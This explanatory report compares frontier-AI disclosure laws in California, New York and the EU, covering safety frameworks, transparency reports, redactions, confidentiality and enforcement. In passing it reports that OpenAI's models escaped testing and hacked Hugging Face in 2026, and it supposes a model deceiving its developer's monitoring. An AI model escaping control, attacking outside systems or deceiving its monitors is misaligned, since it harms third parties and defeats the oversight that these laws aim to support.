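# Mandatory transparency laws as a check on secrecy at frontier AI companies

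## Company secrecy, state secrecy and the arrival of disclosure laws

Mandatory transparency laws for frontier AI require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they assess and manage severe risks. The main ones are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Under all three, companies can withhold trade secrets and security details, and some information goes to officials in confidence. People who follow them disagree about how much the laws reveal. The disagreement stems from a worry that AI companies will drift towards the kind of secrecy that states impose on weapons programmes, where outsiders cannot see the work or force anyone to show it to them.

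### What a company can keep to itself

Most of the important information about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, stays inside the company that built it until the company chooses to disclose it. This includes what training data the developer gathered, how it filtered and mixed them, and which stages of training followed. Users cannot work out these details from the model's answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, cited a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 34% for openness about training data and 31% for openness about their measures against risk.

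A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model, with or without the safeguards the company built around it. Some developers publish their weights. For those who don't, guarding the weights is part of keeping the model safe, and even a strong supporter of disclosure may want them to stay secret.

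Test results are a harder case. Before releasing a model, companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and they usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. When Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2025 that the evidence for such risks had grown, much of their evidence came from system cards and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A good part of the public case for concern about these models therefore depended on what the companies had chosen to publish.

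A company can also use a model internally for weeks or months before it tells anyone that the model exists. If something goes wrong in that time, outsiders may never hear of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident had a victim outside OpenAI, but there might be no outside witness if a model deceived its own developer's monitoring systems.

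### Trade secrecy and classification

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, use versions of this definition. A training recipe easily meets it, but a list of failed safety tests is a less clear case because releasing the list might embarrass the company more than it would help a rival.

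Classification is a state's formal power to restrict information on security grounds, with clearances, need-to-know access and penalties for disclosure. In the United States, the general rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order sets three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how much damage a disclosure could do.

Company secrecy and state secrecy differ in who decides what to withhold, who may see it, what happens to someone who discloses it, and who can force its release.

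A company decides for itself what to treat as a trade secret, without filing an application, and a judge reviews the claim only if a dispute reaches court. Only an official with authority from the president, directly or by delegation, can classify information, and that official must be able to describe the damage its release would do. The executive order on classification also covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so an AI company's own research does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. Some statutes create exceptions. The best known is the Atomic Energy Act, which can restrict nuclear weapons data even when a private person develops them.

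A company can show its trade secrets to anyone it chooses, including staff, contractors, outside testers and investors, though it usually has them sign a confidentiality agreement first. To read classified documents, a person needs a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know, meaning that their official work requires the information. Companies can adopt the need-to-know rule and confine a project to a small team without a law requiring it.

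Someone who leaks a trade secret mostly faces dismissal and a civil suit, though the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret for another party's commercial benefit, and up to fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. A rival who works out the same method independently has done nothing wrong, and federal law protects an employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government in confidence. Criminal law plays a much larger role in protecting classified defence information. The Espionage Act carries up to ten years in prison on each of its main counts, and US courts have not accepted a public-interest defence.

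The gap is widest on forced release. A court can order a company to produce a trade secret in a lawsuit, normally under terms that limit who reads it. A regulator can demand one if a statute gives it the power, and a legislature can require companies to publish certain things in future, which is the power that the disclosure laws use. Classified information stays under the control of the executive branch. A citizen can ask for a declassification review or sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges rarely overrule security officials, and a state legislature has no say. (One thing cuts the other way. Classified records come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, with exceptions, whereas a trade secret can last for ever.)

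From here on, these four questions are the test of whether secrecy at AI companies is coming to resemble classification. The resemblance would grow if officials began to decide what a company withheld, if access came to depend on clearances, if employees who spoke out risked prison, or if no court, regulator or legislature could get the information. A company that simply stopped publishing would be more secretive but not much more like a weapons laboratory, and a law that made it publish again would do nothing about classification.

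### From voluntary frameworks to law

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required them to. A safety framework is a company's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. It typically lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions to take if a model acquires them. Developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and protocols. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which called for companies to be transparent with the public and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

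California's first attempt to turn such promises into law, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, would have required much more than publication. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before training a large model, build in a way to shut it down completely, and submit to yearly independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

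Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. He was open to state regulation, however, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act.

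Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. Their group published the California Report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they do about risk and outsiders can check the claims. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener took up this advice in his new bill, SB 53. The bill had until then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he added duties for companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented these duties as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

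The next day, 10 July 2025, the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU already had a statute, the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August, and the code was meant to tell companies how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

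Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the rules that applied before training and the compulsory audits. It mainly kept requirements for publication, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acted because publishing a framework had become good practice in the industry, but some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

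New York's law was also narrowed, but after the governor had signed it. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In her signing memorandum, she criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the substance of the act with a text that closely follows California's, with some differences, as the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The new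 version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California is now moving back towards SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin reported. In September Newsom ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans, an order that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, and they concern inspection and control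 more than public disclosure.

### Whom the laws cover

All three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, to identify models. The American laws also use a test of company size.

| Category | Training compute | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 operations | No test |
| Large frontier developer (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included |
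| Provider of a general-purpose model (EU AI Act) | More than 10^23 operations, as a guide | No test |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (EU AI Act) | More than 10^25 operations | No test |

If 100,000 chips each sustained 10^15 operations a second, they would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Both American laws count the computation used in later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as in the original training run, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there.

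The EU's thresholds are lower and serve different purposes. Reaching the 10^23 threshold indicates that a model is general-purpose, but the model's actual range of abilities can override the threshold in either direction, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and the code's safety and security chapter applies only to their providers. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. A firm that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

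Compute is attractive as a legal test because a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree first on how dangerous the model is. But it is still a proxy, and Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The legislature largely conceded the point when it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

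The revenue test spares start-ups some obligations. In both states, only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act instead used a spending threshold of $100 million. Under the revenue test, a company with plenty of investors' money and almost no sales could train a model past 10^26 operations and use it only internally without having to publish any document, because the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model to others. The company would still have to report a critical safety incident to the state, but neither state's law sets a civil penalty for a company of its size that fails to do so.

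## What the three laws require companies to publish

### California's safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, put it into practice, comply with it and post it prominently on its website. The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

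The incident must also be one of three kinds: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts with no meaningful human supervision and carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring advice and a chatbot's harmful conversation with one teenager fall outside the definition, so SB 53 does not require a company to publish an assessment of them.

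The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, namely how it:

1. builds national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them
3. applies precautions in the light of the results
4. reviews the results and the precautions when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house
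5. uses third parties to assess the risks and the precautions
6. updates the framework, and decides when it has modified a model enough to owe the public a new report
7. secures unreleased model weights against tampering and theft
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, four narrowly defined events that it must report to the state
9. makes sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens
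10. assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. Each company picks its own thresholds and decides what precautions to take when a model crosses one. On the fifth subject, a company that never uses outside evaluators could arguably comply by writing that it uses none.

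The company must follow its written framework, which is the main change from the voluntary frameworks. How much this constrains the company depends on the wording. A company that has committed to hold back any model that passes a certain test of biological-weapons skill breaks the law by releasing one, but if the framework only commits senior staff to consider the result, almost any release complies.

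The company must review its framework at least once a year, but it doesn't have to publish anything if the review leads to no change. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The wording doesn't stop it from applying the new version immediately, so it could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish its justification nearly a month later. Outsiders can then read the justification and compare the two versions, which they had no right to do when frameworks were voluntary.

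### Transparency reports, internal use and false statements

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The report has two levels. The first requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to give its website address, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this is about catastrophic risk, and most of it would appear in ordinary marketing.

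Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. They do not have to publish the assessments themselves. A company that already issues a system card can include everything there.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule in writing, and the statute does not require Cal OES to approve that schedule. The statute also does not list what a summary must contain. The summaries are confidential, but they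 are the only routine document under SB 53 from which an official might learn of a dangerous model before its release.

The rule against false statements applies to all these documents but is not confined to them, so it would seem to cover blog posts and testimony to a committee as well as the confidential summaries. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable belief is no defence.

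SB 53's rule against misleading statements probably does more than any other part of the law to make the summaries worth reading. A company that ran ten tests and described only the seven that went well would risk breaking the rule, even if every sentence it published was true. But the rule applies only to statements, so a company that stays silent about a danger its framework does not cover probably hasn't misstated anything.

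### What New York adds

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats nearly all of this, often word for word. It covers the same ten subjects and has the same 30-day rule, two levels of transparency report and ban on false statements.

The framework requirements in California and New York differ by a few words. California's framework "describes" how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York's "describes in detail" how the company "handles" it. "Handles" suggests something the company already does, whereas an approach can be an intention. No court has ruled on the difference, because the New York law is not yet in force. Most companies will presumably post one framework for both states, in which case Californians will also get the level of detail New York requires.

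A New York company can ask to report on internal use on a schedule other than every three months, but the state has to agree. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, so federal agencies could keep some work outside the law. New York's RAISE Act has no such exception.

New York requires an ownership disclosure statement, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material facts change. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without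 their contact details, but the act does not make clear whether the list will name the owners.

These statements go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which recovers its costs from the large frontier developers. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department can now oversee large AI developers outside the financial industry. The office can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is a duty to send frameworks to the office. An agency in New York could therefore add publication duties by regulation, while California would need another act of the legislature. This power may matter more than the extra detail in the framework.

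The office is still small and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

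### What Europe requires, and who reads it

The EU requires far more information than either state, and much less of it has to reach the public.

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider's four duties include keeping technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, can request this documentation. The provider must give companies that want to build the model into their own products a separate set of documents that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

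Only the fourth duty produces something for the general public. The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, following an official template that the Commission issued in 2025, as EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) noted. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk, but it must still publish this summary. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a similar requirement, though a separate Californian law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The summary may help a newspaper find out whether a company used its archive, but readers can learn little from it about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

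Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, but it does not require them to publish anything. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these broad duties into specific documents for companies that sign the code. The first is a Safety and Security Framework. It covers much of the same ground as the framework California requires, but the company must also justify its criteria for an acceptable risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted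 framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

The second document, the Model Report, must contain much more than an American transparency report has to. The company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must provide all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether a score means what the company says it means. The report also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything), a description of the security measures, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a high-level plan for developing the model over the next six months.

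The company must give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. It must then update the report when something undermines the safety case, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

The public gets much less, because under Measure 10.2 of the code, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they remove sensitive material first. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks a company has already fully assessed.

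The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company has to decide first. It could argue that the public doesn't need a summary because the AI Office already has the full report. But outside researchers sometimes find flaws that both a company and its regulator have missed, and signatories are supposed to interpret the code's measures in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Treating a public summary as necessary therefore seems closer to the spirit of the code, but a reluctant company would find the opposite reading easier to defend. Even if the AI Office disagreed with the company, it would be enforcing the Act, and Article 55 does not require publication.

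### Penalties and enforcement

In California, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a misleading sentence that appears in three system cards counts as one violation or three.

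New York penalizes the same failures, with fines of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state also charges $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $60 million. California's maximum for a single violation would be $1 million, and New York's highest would be $3 million. Fines of that size are unlikely to decide whether a large company publishes an embarrassing result, but the publicity from a lawsuit or the documents disclosed in it might. In November, the California Attorney General's Office announced a suit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public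 by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models during the first year they applied. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that it gained that power on schedule on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now request documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers over frontier AI that any government has claimed.

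The AI Office plans to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's practices with the company. The European Commission calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

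Just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 still apply, although some people concluded that the EU had delayed the whole Act. In a small change, the Commission now judges whether codes of practice cover those two articles, a task previously shared by the AI Office and a board of national representatives.

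### One release in three places

Suppose a software company called Tarn has offices in San Francisco and New York, had $2 billion in revenue last year, and has signed the EU code. On 1 February 2027 it approves and starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations for its first frontier model, Heron. Staff in both offices work on the model, and on 1 April they begin using it for their own programming. Tarn releases it in California, New York and the EU on 1 June.

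Tarn becomes a large frontier developer on the day training starts, four months before it has anything to sell. Neither state gives it a grace period, so its framework should be online that day, and it should already have filed its ownership statement in New York. Tarn also knows from its own plans that Heron will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The code then gives Tarn four weeks from that notice to approve its EU framework, and Tarn must in any case approve it at least two weeks before release.

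| Document | Due | Tarn's date | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership disclosure statement (New York) | Before work on the model in the state | 1 February | Department of Financial Services; the public sees a list of filers |
| Safety framework (California, New York) | From the start of training; changes within 30 days | 1 February | The public |
| Notice of a model with systemic risk (EU) | Within two weeks of knowing that it will qualify | 15 February | European Commission |
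| Safety framework (EU code) | Within five business days of approval | 22 March at the latest | AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | On or before release | 1 June | The public |
| Model Report (EU code) | By release | 1 June | AI Office; the public gets a summary if necessary |
| Training-content summary (EU) | By release | 1 June | The public |
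| Downstream documentation (EU) | By release | 1 June | Companies building on Heron |
| Technical documentation (EU) | On request | Ready by 1 June | AI Office and national authorities |
| Internal-use summaries (California, New York) | Every three months, or on another schedule | About 1 July, then quarterly | Cal OES and the Department of Financial Services |
| Updated Model Report (EU code) | At least every six months for top models | 1 December | AI Office |

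One system card can serve as the transparency report in both states. If Tarn is running late with its Model Report, the AI Office may allow it up to 15 more business days, until 22 June, provided Tarn is acting in good faith and promptly submits an interim version. The date for the first internal-use summary is an estimate, because neither state's law specifies when the three months begin. The summary may therefore arrive after the release, when Tarn's staff have already been using Heron for three months.

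Suppose Heron scored just below Tarn's own danger threshold in a test of whether it could help a novice grow a pathogen. Tarn has to summarise the assessment and its result in the system card. A sentence reporting that Heron stayed below the threshold might be enough, but it could mislead readers if it left out how close the score was. The AI Office would see the score, the scoring method, any comparison with human performance, at least five sample answers and Tarn's reasons for thinking the margin wide enough. A company that wanted to build a laboratory assistant on Heron would get a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, which might not mention the test.

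Europeans can also read the system card on the web, so the weakness of Measure 10.2 would do little harm in this case. That weakness would matter more if Tarn had trained Heron with 5 × 10^25 operations, because neither state's law would then cover the model, though every EU duty would still apply. The training-content summary would then be the only document that the three laws were certain to require Tarn to publish.

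## How the laws let companies withhold trade secrets and security details

California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer like Tarn redact passages from the framework or transparency report it must publish, but only if it needs to do so to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey another law. New York's *A. 9449* has a nearly identical clause, so a company can post the same redacted version for both states.

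### What the American clause allows

The list omits some of the most common reasons for secrecy. A company cannot remove a passage because it is embarrassing, might start a lawsuit or might lower the share price. It also cannot remove commercial information that is not a trade secret, such as the name of a testing contractor it would prefer rivals not to know.

The trade-secret ground for withholding information leaves the most room for argument because neither act defines "trade secret." California's general trade-secret statute follows a model law whose official commentary extends protection to negative results, such as costly research showing that a process does not work. A company could therefore argue that its failed attempts to make a model refuse dangerous requests are trade secrets, since a rival who read about them could avoid the same mistakes. New York's courts have traditionally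 used an older definition that requires continuous use in the business and excludes information about single events, so one bad test score would fit it poorly. How either definition applies to a safety framework is still unsettled.

The public safety exception is nearly as easy to stretch. Almost everyone would want a company to withhold the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. But a company could also claim that disclosing any weakness might attract people to exploit it, and use that argument to withhold most bad results.

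The main limit on redactions is that they must be "necessary". If removing one number protects the secret, removing the whole paragraph is not necessary. The redaction must also be necessary in fact, whatever the company believed. The rule against false statements excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the redaction clause has no such exception. A large frontier developer that removed too much in good faith would still have published a noncompliant document and could face the usual penalty.

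A company that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, so a note might read "two sentences on alarm settings, removed for cybersecurity". Both acts refer to the redaction in the singular, which suggests that each redaction needs its own description, though a company might try to cover many with one general note.

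This duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If a company has found a security flaw but not yet fixed it, even a vague description could help attackers find it, so the company can leave the description out. That is sensible, but readers cannot tell whether an unexplained redaction is justified.

The company must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither act specifies when the five years begin, though the date of the redaction seems the natural reading. Neither requires the company to restore a passage once the reason for removing it no longer applies, such as when engineers have fixed the flaw or rivals have discovered the method. A passage can therefore stay redacted after the company has deleted the only copy that would show whether the redaction was justified.

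The clause applies only to published documents. It does not let a company redact the incident reports and internal-use summaries it sends to officials, although the company writes the summaries and can decide how much detail to include.

### Who checks a redaction

Neither state requires a company to get approval before making a redaction or to routinely send officials the full text. Cal OES staff who want to read a company's framework go to the company's website and see the same redacted version as the public.

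Outsiders have no procedure for contesting a redaction. Only the attorneys general can sue for the main penalties, so a researcher who thinks a company has redacted too much can do little more than ask one of them to investigate.

Regulations could fill part of this gap in New York but probably not in California. SB 53 authorises Cal OES to make regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies may follow instead of the state's. Cal OES cannot use that power to define "necessary" or demand unredacted frameworks. New York's office has broader powers, which could include requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The act does not specify whether companies would have to send the full or the redacted version, but a rule could presumably require the full one.

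Under such a rule, the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law to keep frameworks confidential, because the RAISE Act's own exemption from public-records law covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but not frameworks. The general exemptions protect trade secrets and information about computer security, but an agency must justify using them when someone requests a document. Companies would probably press for firmer protection before handing over the full text.

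The attorneys general of California and New York have wider powers. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records when they investigate suspected violations of law. New York's Executive Law gives its attorney general a similar power when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business. Either official could probably obtain the text a company had retained, and a lawsuit would give them access to more of the company's files.

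These powers make a dishonest redaction risky, but they are a poor substitute for routine inspection. An attorney general needs a reason to investigate, and a redaction may remove the sentence that would have provided one. An employee could report the redaction instead. SB 53 protects staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act to the attorney general, and an unjustified redaction would be a violation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

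### Two versions in Europe

The EU code has companies prepare one version for officials and, where necessary, a summary for the public. Measure 10.2 of the code (Samwald et al.) lets companies leave out of the summary anything that would undermine their safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is broader than "trade secrets" and would probably cover the testing contractor's name.

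The company does not have to mark what it has left out of a summary or explain why, so readers may not realise that anything is missing. The American clause serves the public better here, because it normally requires a company to say that it has removed something. The code requires a public summary of a Model Report to include at least high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the precautions, but it sets no such minimum for a summary of a framework.

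The AI Office, by contrast, receives the whole framework under Measure 1.4 and, under Measure 7.7, the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. That exception seems to cover an American company whose tests used nuclear weapons data restricted under the Atomic Energy Act, because it is not limited to European laws. But since a law must require the redaction, a security agency's request would not be enough, nor would the company's wish to protect a trade secret.

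The rules are weaker on reports by outside evaluators. A company must include any that are available, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If its evaluators signed a strict confidentiality agreement, the company might be able to keep their report from the AI Office, though it would still have to supply all test results relevant to systemic risk. The company must also keep detailed documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and show it to the AI Office on request.

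These commitments bind only companies that signed the code. The AI Office can use its legal powers with any other provider, and with a signatory whose documents seem inadequate. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it for an evaluation. This access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

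### The confidentiality duty in Article 78

Companies can hand over this much partly because Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what officials may do with it. The article covers the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*). They must keep what they obtain confidential, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information (including source code), public and national security, and the conduct of inspections and legal proceedings. They must also guard the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), a year before the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

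The protection for trade secrets does not apply in cases exempted by the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities can still issue warnings and exchange information with one another, and the Commission can share confidential material with a regulator outside the EU if the two have a confidentiality arrangement.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see this design as proportionate because more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience. That describes the Act's structure well, but the design works as a check on companies only if that audience is competent and willing to act, since nobody else can see what the company wrote.

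Oxford Law Blogs (2025) was harsher, arguing that regulators may disclose information only where this is "strictly necessary" and that a company can often obstruct access simply by asserting that something is secret. The first point misreads Article 78, which applies "strictly necessary" to the data officials may request, not to disclosure. A company can still use that limit to object that a request goes too far. The second point is stronger, because Article 78 contains no procedure for testing a company's claim that something is secret.

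The 2026 regulation sets out a procedure for handling confidentiality claims in cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document, provide a redacted version and describe each redaction without revealing its content. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim, or decide that an overriding interest favours disclosure. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission can issue a reasoned decision with a date for release.

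Neither American state has a comparable procedure for redactions. But the European procedure exists mainly to let a company facing a fine see the evidence against it. It begins only after the Commission has opened proceedings, and it gives outsiders no right to challenge a company's confidentiality claim.

Under the EU's general law on public access to documents, a 2001 regulation, anyone in the EU can still ask the Commission for a document it holds. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a Model Report would probably fail, but the Commission would have to consider the public interest before refusing.

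### Reports that stay inside state government

The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents, but SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports sent to Cal OES, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports. The exemption covers each report in full, including parts that contain no secrets, and the law has no public-interest override.

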